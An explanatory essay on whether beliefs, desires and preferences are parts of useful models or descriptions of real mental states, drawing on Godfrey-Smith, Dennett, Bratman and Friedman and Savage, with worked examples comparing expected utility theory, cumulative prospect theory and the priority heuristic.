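# Modelling people versus describing what people are really like

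## Two ways to theorise about people

Theories of mind and theories of choice explain what people do by attributing beliefs, preferences and plans to them. Philosophers, economists and, more recently, AI researchers disagree about what these attributions mean. Some treat beliefs and preferences as parts of a model, which they judge by what it helps them predict and understand. Others think a theory of people should describe what human minds actually contain and how they work.

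Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do by their beliefs, desires and other mental states. For example, Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, describe a man called Franz who goes out for a cappuccino because he prefers to drink coffee and believes that Starbucks has some and his office has none. His trip makes sense only if he has both the preference and the belief.

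We can take the reply in two ways. The speaker may be applying a useful model to the colleague, in which treating her as having a want and a belief leads us to expect that she will walk to the café and return with a cup. Or the speaker may be reporting that she really was in a state of wanting coffee and in another state of believing the café had some, and that the two together caused her to go. The difference usually doesn't matter, but it does if she walks to the café at eleven every day out of habit, with no thought of coffee until she reaches the counter. The prediction is still correct, so a speaker who was only using the model has nothing to defend, but one who was reporting her mental states has said something false, or at least something that now needs defending.

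In economics the two readings are called behaviourism and mentalism. Behaviourism is the view that the preferences and beliefs in a theory of choice only redescribe behaviour. Mentalism is the view that they refer to real mental states. Dietrich and List put these states on a par with electrons, because nobody observes either directly but the best theories include both. A user of models doesn't have to be a behaviourist, since one can apply the café model and leave open what happens in the colleague's head. The realist reading can also require claiming a lot about someone on evidence as slight as an empty chair. *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma 2021) describes a traditional picture in which the desire and the belief cause the action and are also the person's reasons for it, which she could consult while deliberating.

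### Models and their targets

A model is a simplified hypothetical system that people compare with a real one to understand or predict it. The real system is called the model's target. Population genetics provides a clear example because it doesn't involve anyone's reasons or feelings. In *Folk Psychology as a Model*, the philosopher of science Godfrey-Smith (2005) uses the one-locus model of natural selection, which follows a single gene.

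Suppose the gene comes in two variants, A1 and A2, with frequencies p and q, where p + q = 1. The ICTS course notes *Single-Locus Selection Theory* list the usual assumptions: the population is infinitely large, each individual carries two copies of the gene, mating is random, generations are discrete, and the fitness of each genetic type stays constant. Newborns then carry two copies of A1 with frequency p², one copy of each variant with frequency 2pq, and two copies of A2 with frequency q². If both variants start at one half, and individuals with two copies of A2 leave 80 offspring for every 100 that the others leave, average fitness is 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.95. A1 then makes up 0.5 / 0.95, or about 52.6%, of the gene copies in the next generation.

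That result is certain, but it doesn't describe any real animal. To learn about real moths from it, a biologist has to choose a target (these moths, in this wood) and adopt a construal, which is a user's view of which parts of the model correspond to something in the target, and how closely. One biologist might want only to forecast how common dark wings will be in ten years. Another, using the same equations for the same moths, might hold that a single gene really controls wing colour and that the fitness figures match real differences in survival and breeding. Others might take a position in between, such as trusting the direction of change and little else. If wing colour turns out to depend on four genes, the second biologist was wrong, but the discovery may not contradict anything the first one claimed.

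This is why Godfrey-Smith insists that a model, unlike a theory as philosophers usually understand it, makes no claim about the world by itself. The claims come in a separate commentary, which may be as loose as "what is going on here is something like this", and scientists can revise it without changing the model. Even a wooden model needs such a commentary. Engineers who tow a 1:100 model ship through water cannot multiply its resistance by a hundred to get the resistance of the real ship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* points out that the relation between the two is complicated and nonlinear, and finding it takes a separate study.

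An infinite population is an idealisation, an assumption that modellers know is false of what they are modelling but keep because it makes the model simpler or more useful. Here it removes genetic drift, the random fluctuation in gene frequencies that occurs in finite populations. LibreTexts' *One Locus Models of Selection*, a textbook chapter on the same subject, ignores drift at first and leaves its interaction with selection for a later chapter. An idealisation is less worrying when modellers can remove it like this, because they can then see how much it affected the results.

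The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry separates distortions of this kind from mere omissions. A model of the planets that gives only their positions over time leaves out their colour, but that need not make it false. The entry also reports that some philosophers think certain distortions cannot be removed from a model without dismantling it, and that in some physical systems the behaviour at the idealised limit differs from the behaviour that real systems approach as they near it. So a nearly true assumption is not necessarily harmless. The entry's stock examples of idealisation include the frictionless plane and the omniscient, fully rational agent.

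### Preference, utility and probability

That agent comes from decision theory, the formal study of choice, which starts from preference. A person weakly prefers x to y if she judges x at least as good a choice as y or, on a more behavioural definition, if she tends to pick x when she could have either. Thoma gives both definitions in *Decision Theory*, and choosing one already favours one reading of the café story. The standard theory requires preferences to be transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z) and complete (for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent). Completeness is plainly an idealisation. Thoma gives the example of someone who has lived in Germany all her life and has no preference between living in Nebraska and living in Wyoming, because the question would never occur to her.

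When the chooser is unsure what will happen, the theory needs two more ingredients. Utility is a number for how much she values an outcome. Probability, on the usual reading, is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely she takes a state of the world to be. To get the expected utility of an action A, take each possible state S, multiply its probability by the utility of the outcome that A would have in that state, and add up the results:

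EU(A) = Σ p(S) × u(A, S)

Expected utility theory requires her to choose an action with the highest such sum. In the colleague's case, the two states are that the café has coffee and that it has run out. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.8 to the café having coffee, and that a coffee is worth 10 to her, a wasted walk 0, and a morning at her desk without coffee 4.

EU(go) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8  
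EU(stay) = 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 4 = 4

So she goes. With these utilities, we can also predict that she will stay at her desk once the probability of coffee falls below 0.4, which we could not predict from the plain story about wanting coffee.

The numbers look more informative than they are. If we double every utility and add 5, she still goes, because going has an expected utility of 21 and staying has 13. But the coffee is now worth 25 and the morning at the desk 13, so the coffee is worth less than twice as much as the desk, when before it was worth two and a half times as much. The ratio between differences doesn't change. On both scales, the step from desk to coffee is one and a half times the step from wasted walk to desk.

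Some theorists, whom Thoma calls realists, nevertheless think utility measures something psychological, usually strength of desire. Constructivists treat utilities and probabilities as a convenient way to represent preferences, and they can cite theorems showing that preferences that meet certain conditions can always be represented this way. Neither group has to suppose that the colleague actually multiplied 0.8 by 10, and economists have long treated people merely as if they did such sums.

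AI researchers use related terms. A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation. The colleague's policy might be to go out whenever the office has no coffee and it is not raining, and otherwise to stay. A reward function gives a number for how much an agent values each outcome or action. Reward inference means estimating a person's reward function from her behaviour, and the standard method is inverse reinforcement learning.

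Working backwards from behaviour to attitudes is a much older idea. In 1926, the philosopher Frank Ramsey used expected utility theory to infer a person's beliefs from what she does, and Donald Davidson and David Lewis later built similar accounts of interpretation. According to Thoma, the inference assumes that choices mostly reflect preferences, that preferences mostly satisfy the theory's conditions, and that the resulting utilities and probabilities correspond to the person's actual desires and beliefs. The last assumption is the most problematic because even if an expected utility calculation fits someone's choices, other descriptions may fit them too, and the fit alone gives no reason to infer her desires from this description in particular.

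### Three questions about a model of a person

Arguments about beliefs and preferences often run together questions that need separate answers:

- Does the model predict well what the person will do?
- Do its parts exist in her? Does she have, say, a belief that corresponds to the probability in the model?
- Is it a correct standard for how she ought to choose?

Predicting behaviour well does not establish that the mental states in a model exist. Researchers have fruitfully applied decision theory to rats and pigeons, as Thoma's 2021 paper notes, though the psychology of choice in those animals presumably differs from ours in important ways. A model could also be right that the colleague wants coffee and still predict her behaviour badly because it leaves out her sore knee.

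Dietrich and List take the terms "paramorphic" and "homeomorphic" from the decision theorist Peter Wakker. A paramorphic model gets people's choices right, but its processes do not match the ones behind those choices. A homeomorphic model gets both right. Wakker grants that paramorphic models are good enough for a limited range of phenomena fixed in advance by the researcher. He argues for homeomorphic models largely on the practical ground that concepts with a sound psychological basis are better suited to unforeseen developments. In the café example, a model on which the colleague goes out from habit and a model on which she goes out for coffee both predict that she will be at the counter at eleven, but their predictions differ once the office installs an espresso machine.

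How people ought to choose is a further question. Expected utility theory could be the right standard of rational choice even if it is a poor description of how people choose, or a poor guide for them to follow. Thoma observes that if most people are bad at working out expected utilities, they may do better with simple rules of thumb, and an observer can still use expected utility to judge their choices. A view about what exists in the mind also does not automatically carry over to questions of rationality. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the mentalistic interpretation is preferable for descriptive purposes, but that normative purposes require the behaviouristic one. If that is right, the correct interpretation depends on what decision theory is being used for.

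Realists about belief and desire often use models too. Dietrich and List, who defend mentalism, say that a theory can refer to real mental states while simplifying or idealising them, just as a physical theory simplifies the planet or volcano it refers to. A realist can agree that there is no number 10 in the colleague's head and that her preferences have many gaps, and still maintain that she has a desire for coffee that the number roughly represents.

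Both camps therefore face a difficulty raised in Weisberg's *Validating Idealized Models*. Classical accounts of evidence explain how observations confirm that a hypothesis is true, but much current theorising relies on models that nobody intends as truthful representations. Such models need a test other than plain truth, and the two camps disagree about what that test includes. People who want a workable model judge the café model by whether it fits what the colleague does and helps them understand her well enough for the purpose at hand. Realists also require it to fit her mental states and the way those states produce the walk. They can reject a model that has never missed a prediction if it turns out that she goes to the café to see a friend.

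## Everyday talk of beliefs and desires as a model

Most people who say that a colleague went out because she wanted coffee have never considered whether they are applying a model or reporting her mental states. Godfrey-Smith thinks they don't need to, because folk psychology works well without an answer. He thinks the mistaken idea that it must have one comes from a picture of theories that philosophers of mind borrowed from the philosophy of science.

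On the standard view, called the theory-theory, people understand each other by using a theory of how minds work, much as a physicist uses a theory of electrons. The theory consists of generalisations, such as that people who want something, and believe that a certain action will get it, tend to take that action. Generalisations are true or false, so if folk psychology is a theory of this kind, anyone who uses it is making claims about what goes on in people's heads, and we can ask what those claims are and whether they are right. On the main rival view, simulationism, an interpreter predicts what someone will do by imagining being in that person's position and reasoning from there, without using a theory.

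Godfrey-Smith points out that much of science doesn't consist of generalisations either. He suggests that ordinary people use imaginary minds much as population geneticists use the imaginary populations of the one-locus model.

### Building a profile

A scientific model is usually a family of hypothetical systems made from the same ingredients. In folk psychology, the ingredients are beliefs, desires, memories, hopes, fears, moods and sensations, together with a rough idea of how they interact. Some of them have contents that we express with a that-clause, and these contents are logically related. If the colleague believes that the café opens at eight and that it is now nine, she will normally also believe that it is open. To interpret her, we combine a few of these ingredients into a profile, which may be as simple as "she wants coffee" or as detailed as a biography.

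We can use the profile to predict what she will do, or we can start from something she has already done and look for a profile that would have led to it. Suppose she comes back from the café without a cup. Perhaps she thought the queue was too long, or she only went to see a friend. The two profiles would lead us to expect different things of her tomorrow. Her officemates could argue about them for some time without needing to ask whether a belief is a physical structure in her brain.

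Sometimes we know the relevant facts about a person but not how they will interact. Hardly anyone has a general rule for predicting what someone will do if she is proud of her punctuality, afraid of her manager and already late. Godfrey-Smith suggests that an interpreter can then use simulation, by feeding the imagined states into his own reasoning and seeing what results. Scientists do something comparable when they have no equation for a whole system and run a computer simulation of its parts. So some parts of a single profile can come from general knowledge and others from simulation.

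Heidi Maibom had already used models to solve a different puzzle in 2003. If folk psychology is a theory, people ought to be able to state its laws, but when asked they offer platitudes or nothing. Some philosophers concluded that the knowledge must be tacit, like the knowledge of grammar that linguists attribute to speakers. Maibom answers that people organise this knowledge around models instead of laws, so it can be ordinary knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997, updated late 2025) reports a second advantage she claims, that people can adjust a model to the particular case using whatever else they know about it. Godfrey-Smith agrees with her criticisms, but she draws on a tradition that uses strict formal relations between model and target, such as isomorphism, an exact match of structure. Godfrey-Smith wants a looser resemblance whose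 kind and degree the user can change, and the rest of his argument depends on it.

### The motorway and the law court

A driver on the motorway sees the car in front drift towards an exit and wonders whether the other driver wants to turn off. He only needs to know where that car will be in a few seconds. If "wants to turn off" were merely a label for how drivers behave before they turn off, it would be just as useful to him.

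A jury may have to decide whether a man feared for his life when he fired the fatal shot. His guilt depends on what was going on inside him, so a label that fits his behaviour is not enough. The jurors use the same everyday concepts as the driver but interpret them much more strongly. Godfrey-Smith claims only that courts try to reach such deep conclusions about people, not that they are justified in doing so.

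He expects that people will generally lean towards strong construals when they ask about responsibility, and that weak ones will be enough for pure prediction. A conversation can also drift from one to the other. In April 2003 a US marine applied for conscientious objector status, saying that he did not want to kill people. He had joined only months earlier, when the Iraq war was already brewing. When we ask what he was thinking when he joined, we may at first want only a profile that makes sense of both decisions. Later we may use the same words to ask what literally went through his head at the recruiting office.

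How we construe the model is separate from how detailed we make it. In the simplest version, belief is all or nothing. Asking "how sure was she?" introduces degrees of belief, which decision theorists develop into probabilities. But we can assign the colleague a probability of 0.8 that the café has coffee purely to forecast what she will do, and we can also say simply that she believes it has coffee and mean this as a description of her brain.

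According to Godfrey-Smith, folk psychology itself carries no commitments, though people can commit themselves to a great deal, or to almost nothing, when they use it. He accepts that, as a result, many everyday attributions of belief have no definite truth conditions.

### What happens to eliminativism

In the 1980s and 1990s, philosophers put a lot of effort into working out what folk psychology was committed to, because some of them thought it might turn out to be false. Eliminativists, notably Paul Churchland and Stephen Stich, took seriously the possibility that there are no beliefs or desires. Stich and Ravenscroft, in *What is folk psychology?*, set out the argument roughly like this:

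1. Beliefs and other such states are the posits of a folk theory of mind.
2. That theory is radically false.
3. Therefore beliefs and other such states do not exist.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* mentions the precedents of witches, phlogiston (a substance that burning things supposedly gave off) and caloric (a fluid that supposedly carried heat), which people stopped believing in when they gave up the theories about them. Churchland complained in 1981 that folk psychology explained little about sleep, learning or mental illness, and that it had barely improved since the ancient Greeks.

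The plausibility of the second step depends on how much the folk theory claims. Jerry Fodor took it to claim that beliefs and desires are real inner items that have contents and cause what we do. He also thought it was largely true, which made him the eliminativists' main opponent. Stich, William Ramsey and Joseph Garon thought it claimed even more, because it treats each belief or desire as a separate state that can act on its own. If the colleague wants coffee and also wants to avoid her manager, there should be a fact about which desire made her walk out of the door. But in many neural networks the same connections store everything the network has learned, and it is hard to find anything in them that amounts to one belief acting while another has no effect. They argued that if brains work like that, folk psychology faces a serious problem.

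Daniel Dennett's reading is much weaker. He describes taking an "intentional stance" towards something, which means treating it as a rational agent and predicting that it will do what its beliefs and desires make it rational to do. Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, explains that for Dennett, a person believes whatever the most usefully and widely predictive interpretation of her behaviour attributes to her. Dennett thinks beliefs are about as real as centres of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity may lie in the air under the seat, and nobody will find it by taking the chair apart, but we can still use it to predict when the chair will tip over.

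Two other readings fall between Dennett's and Fodor's. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit think folk psychology makes fairly weak claims about what goes on inside us. Jackson has said these claims are strong in some respects but very safe, because behaviour provides so much evidence for them. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, defends a "minimalist" reading that is compatible with even the most radical developments in cognitive science. On Egan's reading, we mean that the colleague's desire caused her walk, but we take no position on the mechanism, so our claim could still be true if her brain turned out to be one of those networks.

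Godfrey-Smith says that, roughly speaking, none of these people is right about folk psychology itself. Each has described one construal of it, which people may adopt but don't have to. The second step of the eliminativist argument then fails, because a model without a construal contains no claims that could be radically false. He presents this as dissolving the debate.

It's not clear that the model view answers the whole eliminativist challenge. An eliminativist could reply that every strong construal is false of human beings, and that juries are therefore talking nonsense about the man with the gun. Nothing in the model view rules this out, and the argument from neural networks is as good as it ever was against someone who adopts the strong construal. But Godfrey-Smith does block the alarming further conclusion that the driver on the motorway was wrong too, along with everyone who has ever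 said that a friend wanted lunch.

Stich and Ravenscroft raised the separate problem that "folk psychology" can mean more than one thing. It can refer to a theory inside people's heads that they use to predict behaviour, or to the theory implicit in how they talk about the mind. Finding mistakes in the first would not necessarily show that anything was wrong with the second.

According to Godfrey-Smith, cognitive scientists mostly use folk psychology as a source of parts for their own models. Kim Sterelny's work on the evolution of desire keeps only the contrast between states that track how things are and states that represent what the animal wants. A scientist could do the same with belief by dropping the that-clauses and standard logic, and denying that every belief is available to every mental process. Godfrey-Smith thinks it is a bad question whether this would vindicate or refute folk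 psychology. The new model partly resembles the old one, and whether scientists keep using the word "belief" is largely a matter of convenience.

He could respond in the same way to Peter Carruthers, who argues in a 2025 book that the belief-desire model deals badly with habits, fast skilled performance and many actions driven by emotion. These would be counterexamples to a theory of all human action, but for a model they are just cases it doesn't suit. Still, the longer the list gets, the less reason people will have to use the model.

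Radical eliminativism now has almost no defenders. Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski, in *Unreal Beliefs*, the introduction to a journal issue about a book of that name, say this is chiefly because neither everyday life nor the sciences of the mind seem able to do without concepts such as belief and desire. That gives people a reason to keep using these concepts, but little reason to think they describe anyone accurately. Population geneticists would also struggle without models that assume infinite populations, though no real population is infinite.

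### Is everyday talk really neutral?

The book is by Krzysztof Posłajko, who holds a milder view. He thinks beliefs exist, because it takes very little for the word "belief" to apply to someone, but that they aren't real, because the word doesn't pick out a natural property. He also thinks ordinary people are mistaken in taking beliefs, at least implicitly, to be inner causes of behaviour. If he is right that people take beliefs this way, folk psychology is committed to a claim about inner causes after all.

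Part of his evidence comes from Egan, who notes that when we say someone quit smoking because she believed it was damaging her health, we seem to use "because" as we do when we say a fire started because the wiring was overloaded. Kalis replies in *The Folk Are Doing Fine (But the Philosophers Are in Trouble)* that most people who say "because" have no particular theory of causation in mind, and that philosophers can't agree on one either. She suspects that it is mainly philosophers and psychologists who think of beliefs as inner causes.

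She also describes communities that rarely explain behaviour by inner states. In the Moroccan High Atlas, the ethnographer Matthew Carey found people who generally explain what someone does by pointing to other things he does or to how he looks ("he is unshaven"). Comparative linguists have found words for knowing and wanting in every language they studied, but have not found words for believing or intending in all of them. The Russian verb *sčitat'*, which roughly means "believe that", applies to opinions the speaker has taken substantial time to form.

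Kalis makes a good case that everyday talk doesn't include a theory of causation. But someone can know nothing about electricity and still mean that the wiring caused the fire. If we discovered that a puppeteer had been moving the colleague's legs by radio all morning, most of us would take back the claim that she went out because she wanted coffee, even though it had predicted her movements perfectly. So everyday talk does seem to include a small commitment about what goes on inside people, roughly the one Egan describes.

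Godfrey-Smith could answer that a body under radio control might be an unsuitable target for the model, since he allows that people can have a sense of which targets the model suits without having much of a construal. But the body would be unsuitable because of what is going on inside it, so this answer is very close to Egan's position. So folk psychology seems to carry very few commitments, rather than none.

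The findings about language are a bigger problem for another of his assumptions, that there is a single core model which distinguishes beliefs from desires. He set cultural variation aside in 2005. If many languages have no word for believing, the core model may be less widespread than he supposed.

Another objection, from Daniel Stoljar, is that people can use a sentence in many ways even if its meaning is definite. At two minutes to three, people will say that it is three o'clock, whereas a detective checking an alibi would insist on 2:58. "It is three o'clock" still has a definite meaning, and at 2:58 it is false. Perhaps "he wants to turn off" also has a strict meaning, which juries apply although drivers ignore it.

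Godfrey-Smith accepts that this is possible, but says anyone who holds this view has more to explain. If the real standards for having a belief are high, why is it so useful, and so acceptable, to attribute beliefs without evidence that people meet those standards? If the standards are low, why do much higher ones seem to apply in certain settings? He thinks philosophers could answer these questions, and claims only that his own view takes the variety in standards at face value.

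In support, Godfrey-Smith describes a 2003 conference in Canberra. During a discussion of very demanding conditions on having beliefs, concerning a believer's responsibility to recognise reasons, Jackson remarked that he found it obvious that some animals have beliefs. As Godfrey-Smith remembers it, most of the audience didn't feel they had to take sides, but realised they had been thinking about a different kind of interpretation. People who are corrected about the time, by contrast, will usually admit that it is really 2:58. Still, this is one person's impression of the audience, and Stoljar's alternative remains open.

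Curry's version of the model view restores truth conditions to attributions of belief, but makes them relative to the attributor's model. He imagines a parishioner who comes to mass every Sunday and recites the creed, but says at Bible study that she is not sure about "the whole Easter thing". The deacon takes her at her word and concludes that she does not believe in the resurrection. The priest thinks that taking part in the life of the church is the surest sign of belief, and concludes that she does. They agree about everything she does, thinks and feels. For Curry, each may be right relative to his own model of what a believer is like, just as an object may have one colour for a human being and another for a bear. Dennett would favour whichever predicted her behaviour better in the long run, and would say that there was no fact of the matter only if they tied.

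On Curry's view, people can still be wrong about what someone believes. The deacon would be mistaken if the parishioner had been joking at Bible study. But the priest and the deacon do not contradict each other, even though they think they do, and they still have to agree on how to counsel her. Curry expects such deep disagreements to be uncommon, because imitation, teaching and pressure to conform give people similar models.

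The idea that mental states are ingredients in a model also seems odd when we apply it to ourselves. We don't introduce fear to explain why we are running away from a dog in the way that physicists introduced electrons to explain their results. Godfrey-Smith replies that ingredients can enter the model in different ways. We may feel fear, name it and then use it to interpret other people. Once fear is in the model, we connect it to many other things, such as what frightened people notice and what they will do to escape, and most of these connections go well beyond the feeling.

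This explains how we could acquire the concept, but not quite how fear could be open to every construal. A woman who is frightened of a dog takes herself to be in a particular inner state, and if she says that her brother is frightened too, she presumably means that he is in the same one. So a fairly realist construal of fear and pain may be hard to avoid, whatever we say about beliefs.

Godfrey-Smith's proposal that people understand each other by building models is itself a claim about the interpreter's psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the questions of what evidence supports such accounts and how literally to take them. It cites Marc Slors's 2012 warning about a "model-model fallacy", in which theorists use models of mindreading to describe social behaviour that involves no mindreading, and then mistake features of their models for what goes on in people's heads.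 Describing the driver on the motorway as building a model may be an example of this fallacy. Perhaps he just reacts to the drifting car, as people step aside for each other in a corridor, without building any profile of its driver.

Shannon Spaulding does not share the worry. In *Model Theory*, a blog post about her book, she adopts the approach as a general theory of mindreading because she thinks it handles the variety of mindreading better than its rivals do. Godfrey-Smith is more cautious, saying that the resemblance between folk psychology and scientific modelling may be loose or tight, and that some of his points need only a very partial analogy.

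### Building creatures one capacity at a time

Godfrey-Smith suspects that many philosophers who say they are analysing "our concept" of intention or deliberation are really adding new parts to the folk model. A few do so openly. In the mid-1970s Paul Grice proposed a method he called creature construction, in which a philosopher imagines a very simple agent, works out what it can and can't do, and then gives it further capacities one at a time. Michael Bratman later used this method to study what planning adds to an agent that already has beliefs and desires.

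Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* is about agents like us, who have limited time and attention and a great need to coordinate. Imagining a short series of creatures shows why such agents might want plans.

The first creature has only beliefs and desires, and at every moment it does whatever best satisfies the desires it has then. At nine o'clock a friend suggests meeting at the café at eleven. The creature likes the idea, but it can't settle at nine what it will do at eleven, when it may find its email more interesting, so the friend can only guess whether it will turn up.

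The second creature can form intentions, so at nine it decides to be at the café at eleven. This plan leaves out most of the details. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, says that such partial plans settle practical questions, pose problems about means, filter the possible solutions and guide action. The creature has to work out when to leave, and it can turn down a phone call at eleven without weighing the call's merits.

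But suppose the creature reopens the question whenever anything changes, and that this happens twelve times before eleven. The friend then has to go back to guessing what it will do. Each reconsideration also takes 1 unit of effort and has a one in ten chance of turning up a better plan worth 5 units. The expected gain is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the creature loses 0.5 units each time and 6 over the morning.

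The third creature avoids this because it has a habit of leaving its plans alone unless something important comes up. Bratman calls this stability, meaning that a prior intention rationally resists reconsideration. He emphasises cases in which the agent follows its habits without deliberating about whether to reconsider. That makes sense for the third creature, since that deliberation would use up much of the effort the habit saves.

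A fourth creature might have desires about its own desires, such as wanting not to want another coffee, and a fifth might have attitudes towards those desires in turn. Godfrey-Smith calls some of these constructions "rather baroque". He also thinks philosophers are reluctant to admit that they are adding things, because it is then unclear what would make the additions right or wrong. A description of a concept that we all share, by contrast, is wrong if it doesn't match the concept.

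He suggests treating the additions openly as parts of a model and then asking how they relate to real agents. Most of that work remains to be done, but the creatures suggest two tests. The first is whether a new capacity solves a problem that the simpler creature had, and the second is whether people have that capacity. Stability passes the first test as long as the creature loses more by reconsidering than it gains. If reconsidering used up 0.2 units instead of 1, the second creature would gain 0.3 units overall each time and would do better without the habit of stability, at least if nobody were waiting for it. The second test needs evidence about people, who might keep their appointments in some other way, such as by relying on routines or calendar reminders.

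*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), a conference paper, applies something like the second test to two of Bratman's claims: that people form an intention, which ends their deliberation, before they plan, and that forming it switches them from reasoning about ends to reasoning about means. The paper's case against both draws on reinforcement learning, an approach in cognitive science that studies agents who learn from the outcomes of their choices. In many such systems, the agent plans by simulating what different actions would lead to, in order to choose between them. Planning then comes before the decision, and there may be no clear point at which the agent stops thinking about ends. These systems show that an agent can plan without following Bratman's sequence, but they don't show that people plan this way, because reinforcement learning supplies models too.

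Bratman has extended his construction to people who act together. *Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency*, a response to him, features a customer called Dee who wants to buy human-like creatures to carry a heavy table up her steps and play string quartets. One firm offers to make them out of individual planning agents, adding nothing fundamentally new, and the response questions whether their joint activity would be stable enough. Other philosophers have instead asked how much social life is possible without any intentions. They start with simple belief-desire agents and add other psychological resources, partly to understand infants, who don't yet plan.

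A later proposal in Grice's tradition is that rival theories of intentional agency are models with different purposes. Some philosophers think beliefs and desires are enough for intentional action, while others, like Bratman, add intentions as a separate ingredient. At most one of these theories can be right as a description of the human mind, but both may be worth keeping as models. The colleague's desire for coffee may be all we need to predict that she will be at the counter at eleven. But we can better explain why she turned down a phone call for the same time without thinking about it if we say that she already had a plan.

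This seems right, but the two sides still disagree if both take their models to describe the colleague's mind, because either she has a separate state of intending or she doesn't. It also matters when a theorist states the model's purpose. A theorist who states it in advance can still turn out to be wrong, for example if the simpler model keeps predicting that the colleague will go to the café on mornings when she has arranged to be somewhere else. If the theorist waits until the prediction has failed and then says the model was for something different, no observation could ever count against it.

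## Decision theories as as-if models

Economists faced a choice between weak and strong construals of expected utility theory when they began using it to explain gambling and insurance. In 1948 Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage asked why the same person might pay to avoid a risk by buying insurance and pay to take one by buying a lottery ticket. They answered that each extra dollar may add less utility than the last over some ranges of wealth and more over others.

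Friedman and Savage expected readers to object that nobody consults a wiggly curve before buying insurance. Starmer (2004), in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*, quotes their reply at length. They claimed only that, for a particular class of decisions, people behave as if they knew the odds and compared expected utilities. If the theory predicted a buyer's decisions accurately enough, it didn't matter to them whether she would say she did this or whether psychologists could find any sign of it. A theory used this way is an as-if model, which accounts for people's choices without being a claim about what happens in their minds.

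Friedman defended the same method for economics in general in a 1953 essay. He also suggested how a theory with an unrealistic mechanism could predict well. Competition tends to drive out firms that stray too far from maximising profit, so economists can treat the survivors as profit maximisers even if no manager has ever calculated the maximum. Starmer asks whether markets might discipline individuals in a similar way. There is a little evidence that they do. People typically demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and some repeated auctions narrow the gap. But he finds hardly any direct evidence that markets make people conform to expected utility theory.

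Friedman and Savage had at least said which decisions the theory applied to, so it could be proved wrong. But they had little direct evidence about those decisions. In 1952 they added that the theory follows from a few axioms about preference that most readers would not deliberately violate, and they took this as some reason to think that people seldom violate them in practice. Starmer objects that people often accept a principle and then act against it, as Savage himself did.

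The French economist Maurice Allais had devised two choices that cause trouble for the theory. In Starmer's version, people first choose between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2.5 million. Many people take the certain sum in the first choice and the 10% chance in the second, but no utility function allows both. If we set the utility of nothing at zero, taking the certain sum implies that

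u(500,000) > 0.10 × u(2.5 million) + 0.89 × u(500,000)

and therefore that 0.11 × u(500,000) is greater than 0.10 × u(2.5 million). Taking the 10% chance in the second choice implies the reverse. Savage gave the popular answers, decided on reflection that he had made a mistake, and changed the second one.

Behavioural economists responded to such results by adding more psychology to the theory, and many also rejected the as-if method. Moscati (2024), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, cites Colin Camerer and George Loewenstein, who hold that the ultimate test of a theory is how accurately it identifies the actual causes of behaviour. They want a process model, which is intended to describe the psychological steps that produce a choice.

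Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues also want process models, but they don't think behavioural economists have produced any. Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*, complain that the new theories still have people multiplying some function of value by some function of probability, and merely add adjustable parameters. Prospect theorists say, for instance, that people overweight small probabilities. But we observe only people's choices, and we can infer overweighting from them only if we assume that people multiply values by weights.

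### One choice, three theories

Suppose we offer the colleague either £40 for certain or a 50% chance of £100 and otherwise nothing. The gamble pays £50 on average.

To apply expected utility theory, we need a utility function. A common choice is the square root of the amount of money, so that each extra pound adds a little less utility than the one before.

EU(£40) = √40 ≈ 6.3  
EU(gamble) = 0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √0 = 5

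So she takes the £40.

Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, differs from expected utility theory in two main ways. It treats outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what the person has now, and it replaces probabilities with decision weights. With the parameters that Tversky and Kahneman estimated, the value of a gain x and the weight of a probability p of getting it are

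v(x) = x^0.88  
w(p) = p^0.61 / [p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61]^(1/0.61)

A 50% chance then has a weight of about 0.42, which gives

V(£40) = 40^0.88 ≈ 25.7  
V(gamble) = 0.42 × 100^0.88 ≈ 24.2

She takes the £40 again, though only just. In a gamble with several prizes, the weight of each prize is the weight of the chance of winning at least that much minus the weight of the chance of winning more, which is why the theory is called "cumulative". Losses have their own weighting function, and a loss counts 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size.

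Under the priority heuristic, the colleague compares the options one feature at a time, without multiplying values by probabilities. She starts with their worst outcomes, which are £40 and nothing. If these differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize, she takes the option with the better worst outcome. A tenth of £100 is £10, so she takes the £40 without using the probabilities. If the difference had been less than £10, she would have compared the chances of the worst outcomes. If those chances differed by at least 10 percentage points, she would have chosen the option with the smaller chance of its worst outcome. Otherwise, she would have chosen the option with the larger top prize.

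All three theories predict the same choice, so when she takes the £40 we learn nothing about which of them is right. Other offers would separate them:

| Offer | Expected utility (square root) | Cumulative prospect theory (1992 parameters) | Priority heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| £40, or a 50% chance of £100 | £40 | £40 | £40 |
| £30, or a 50% chance of £100 | £30 | Gamble | £30 |
| £40, or a 50% chance of £100 and otherwise £15 | Gamble | Gamble | £40 |

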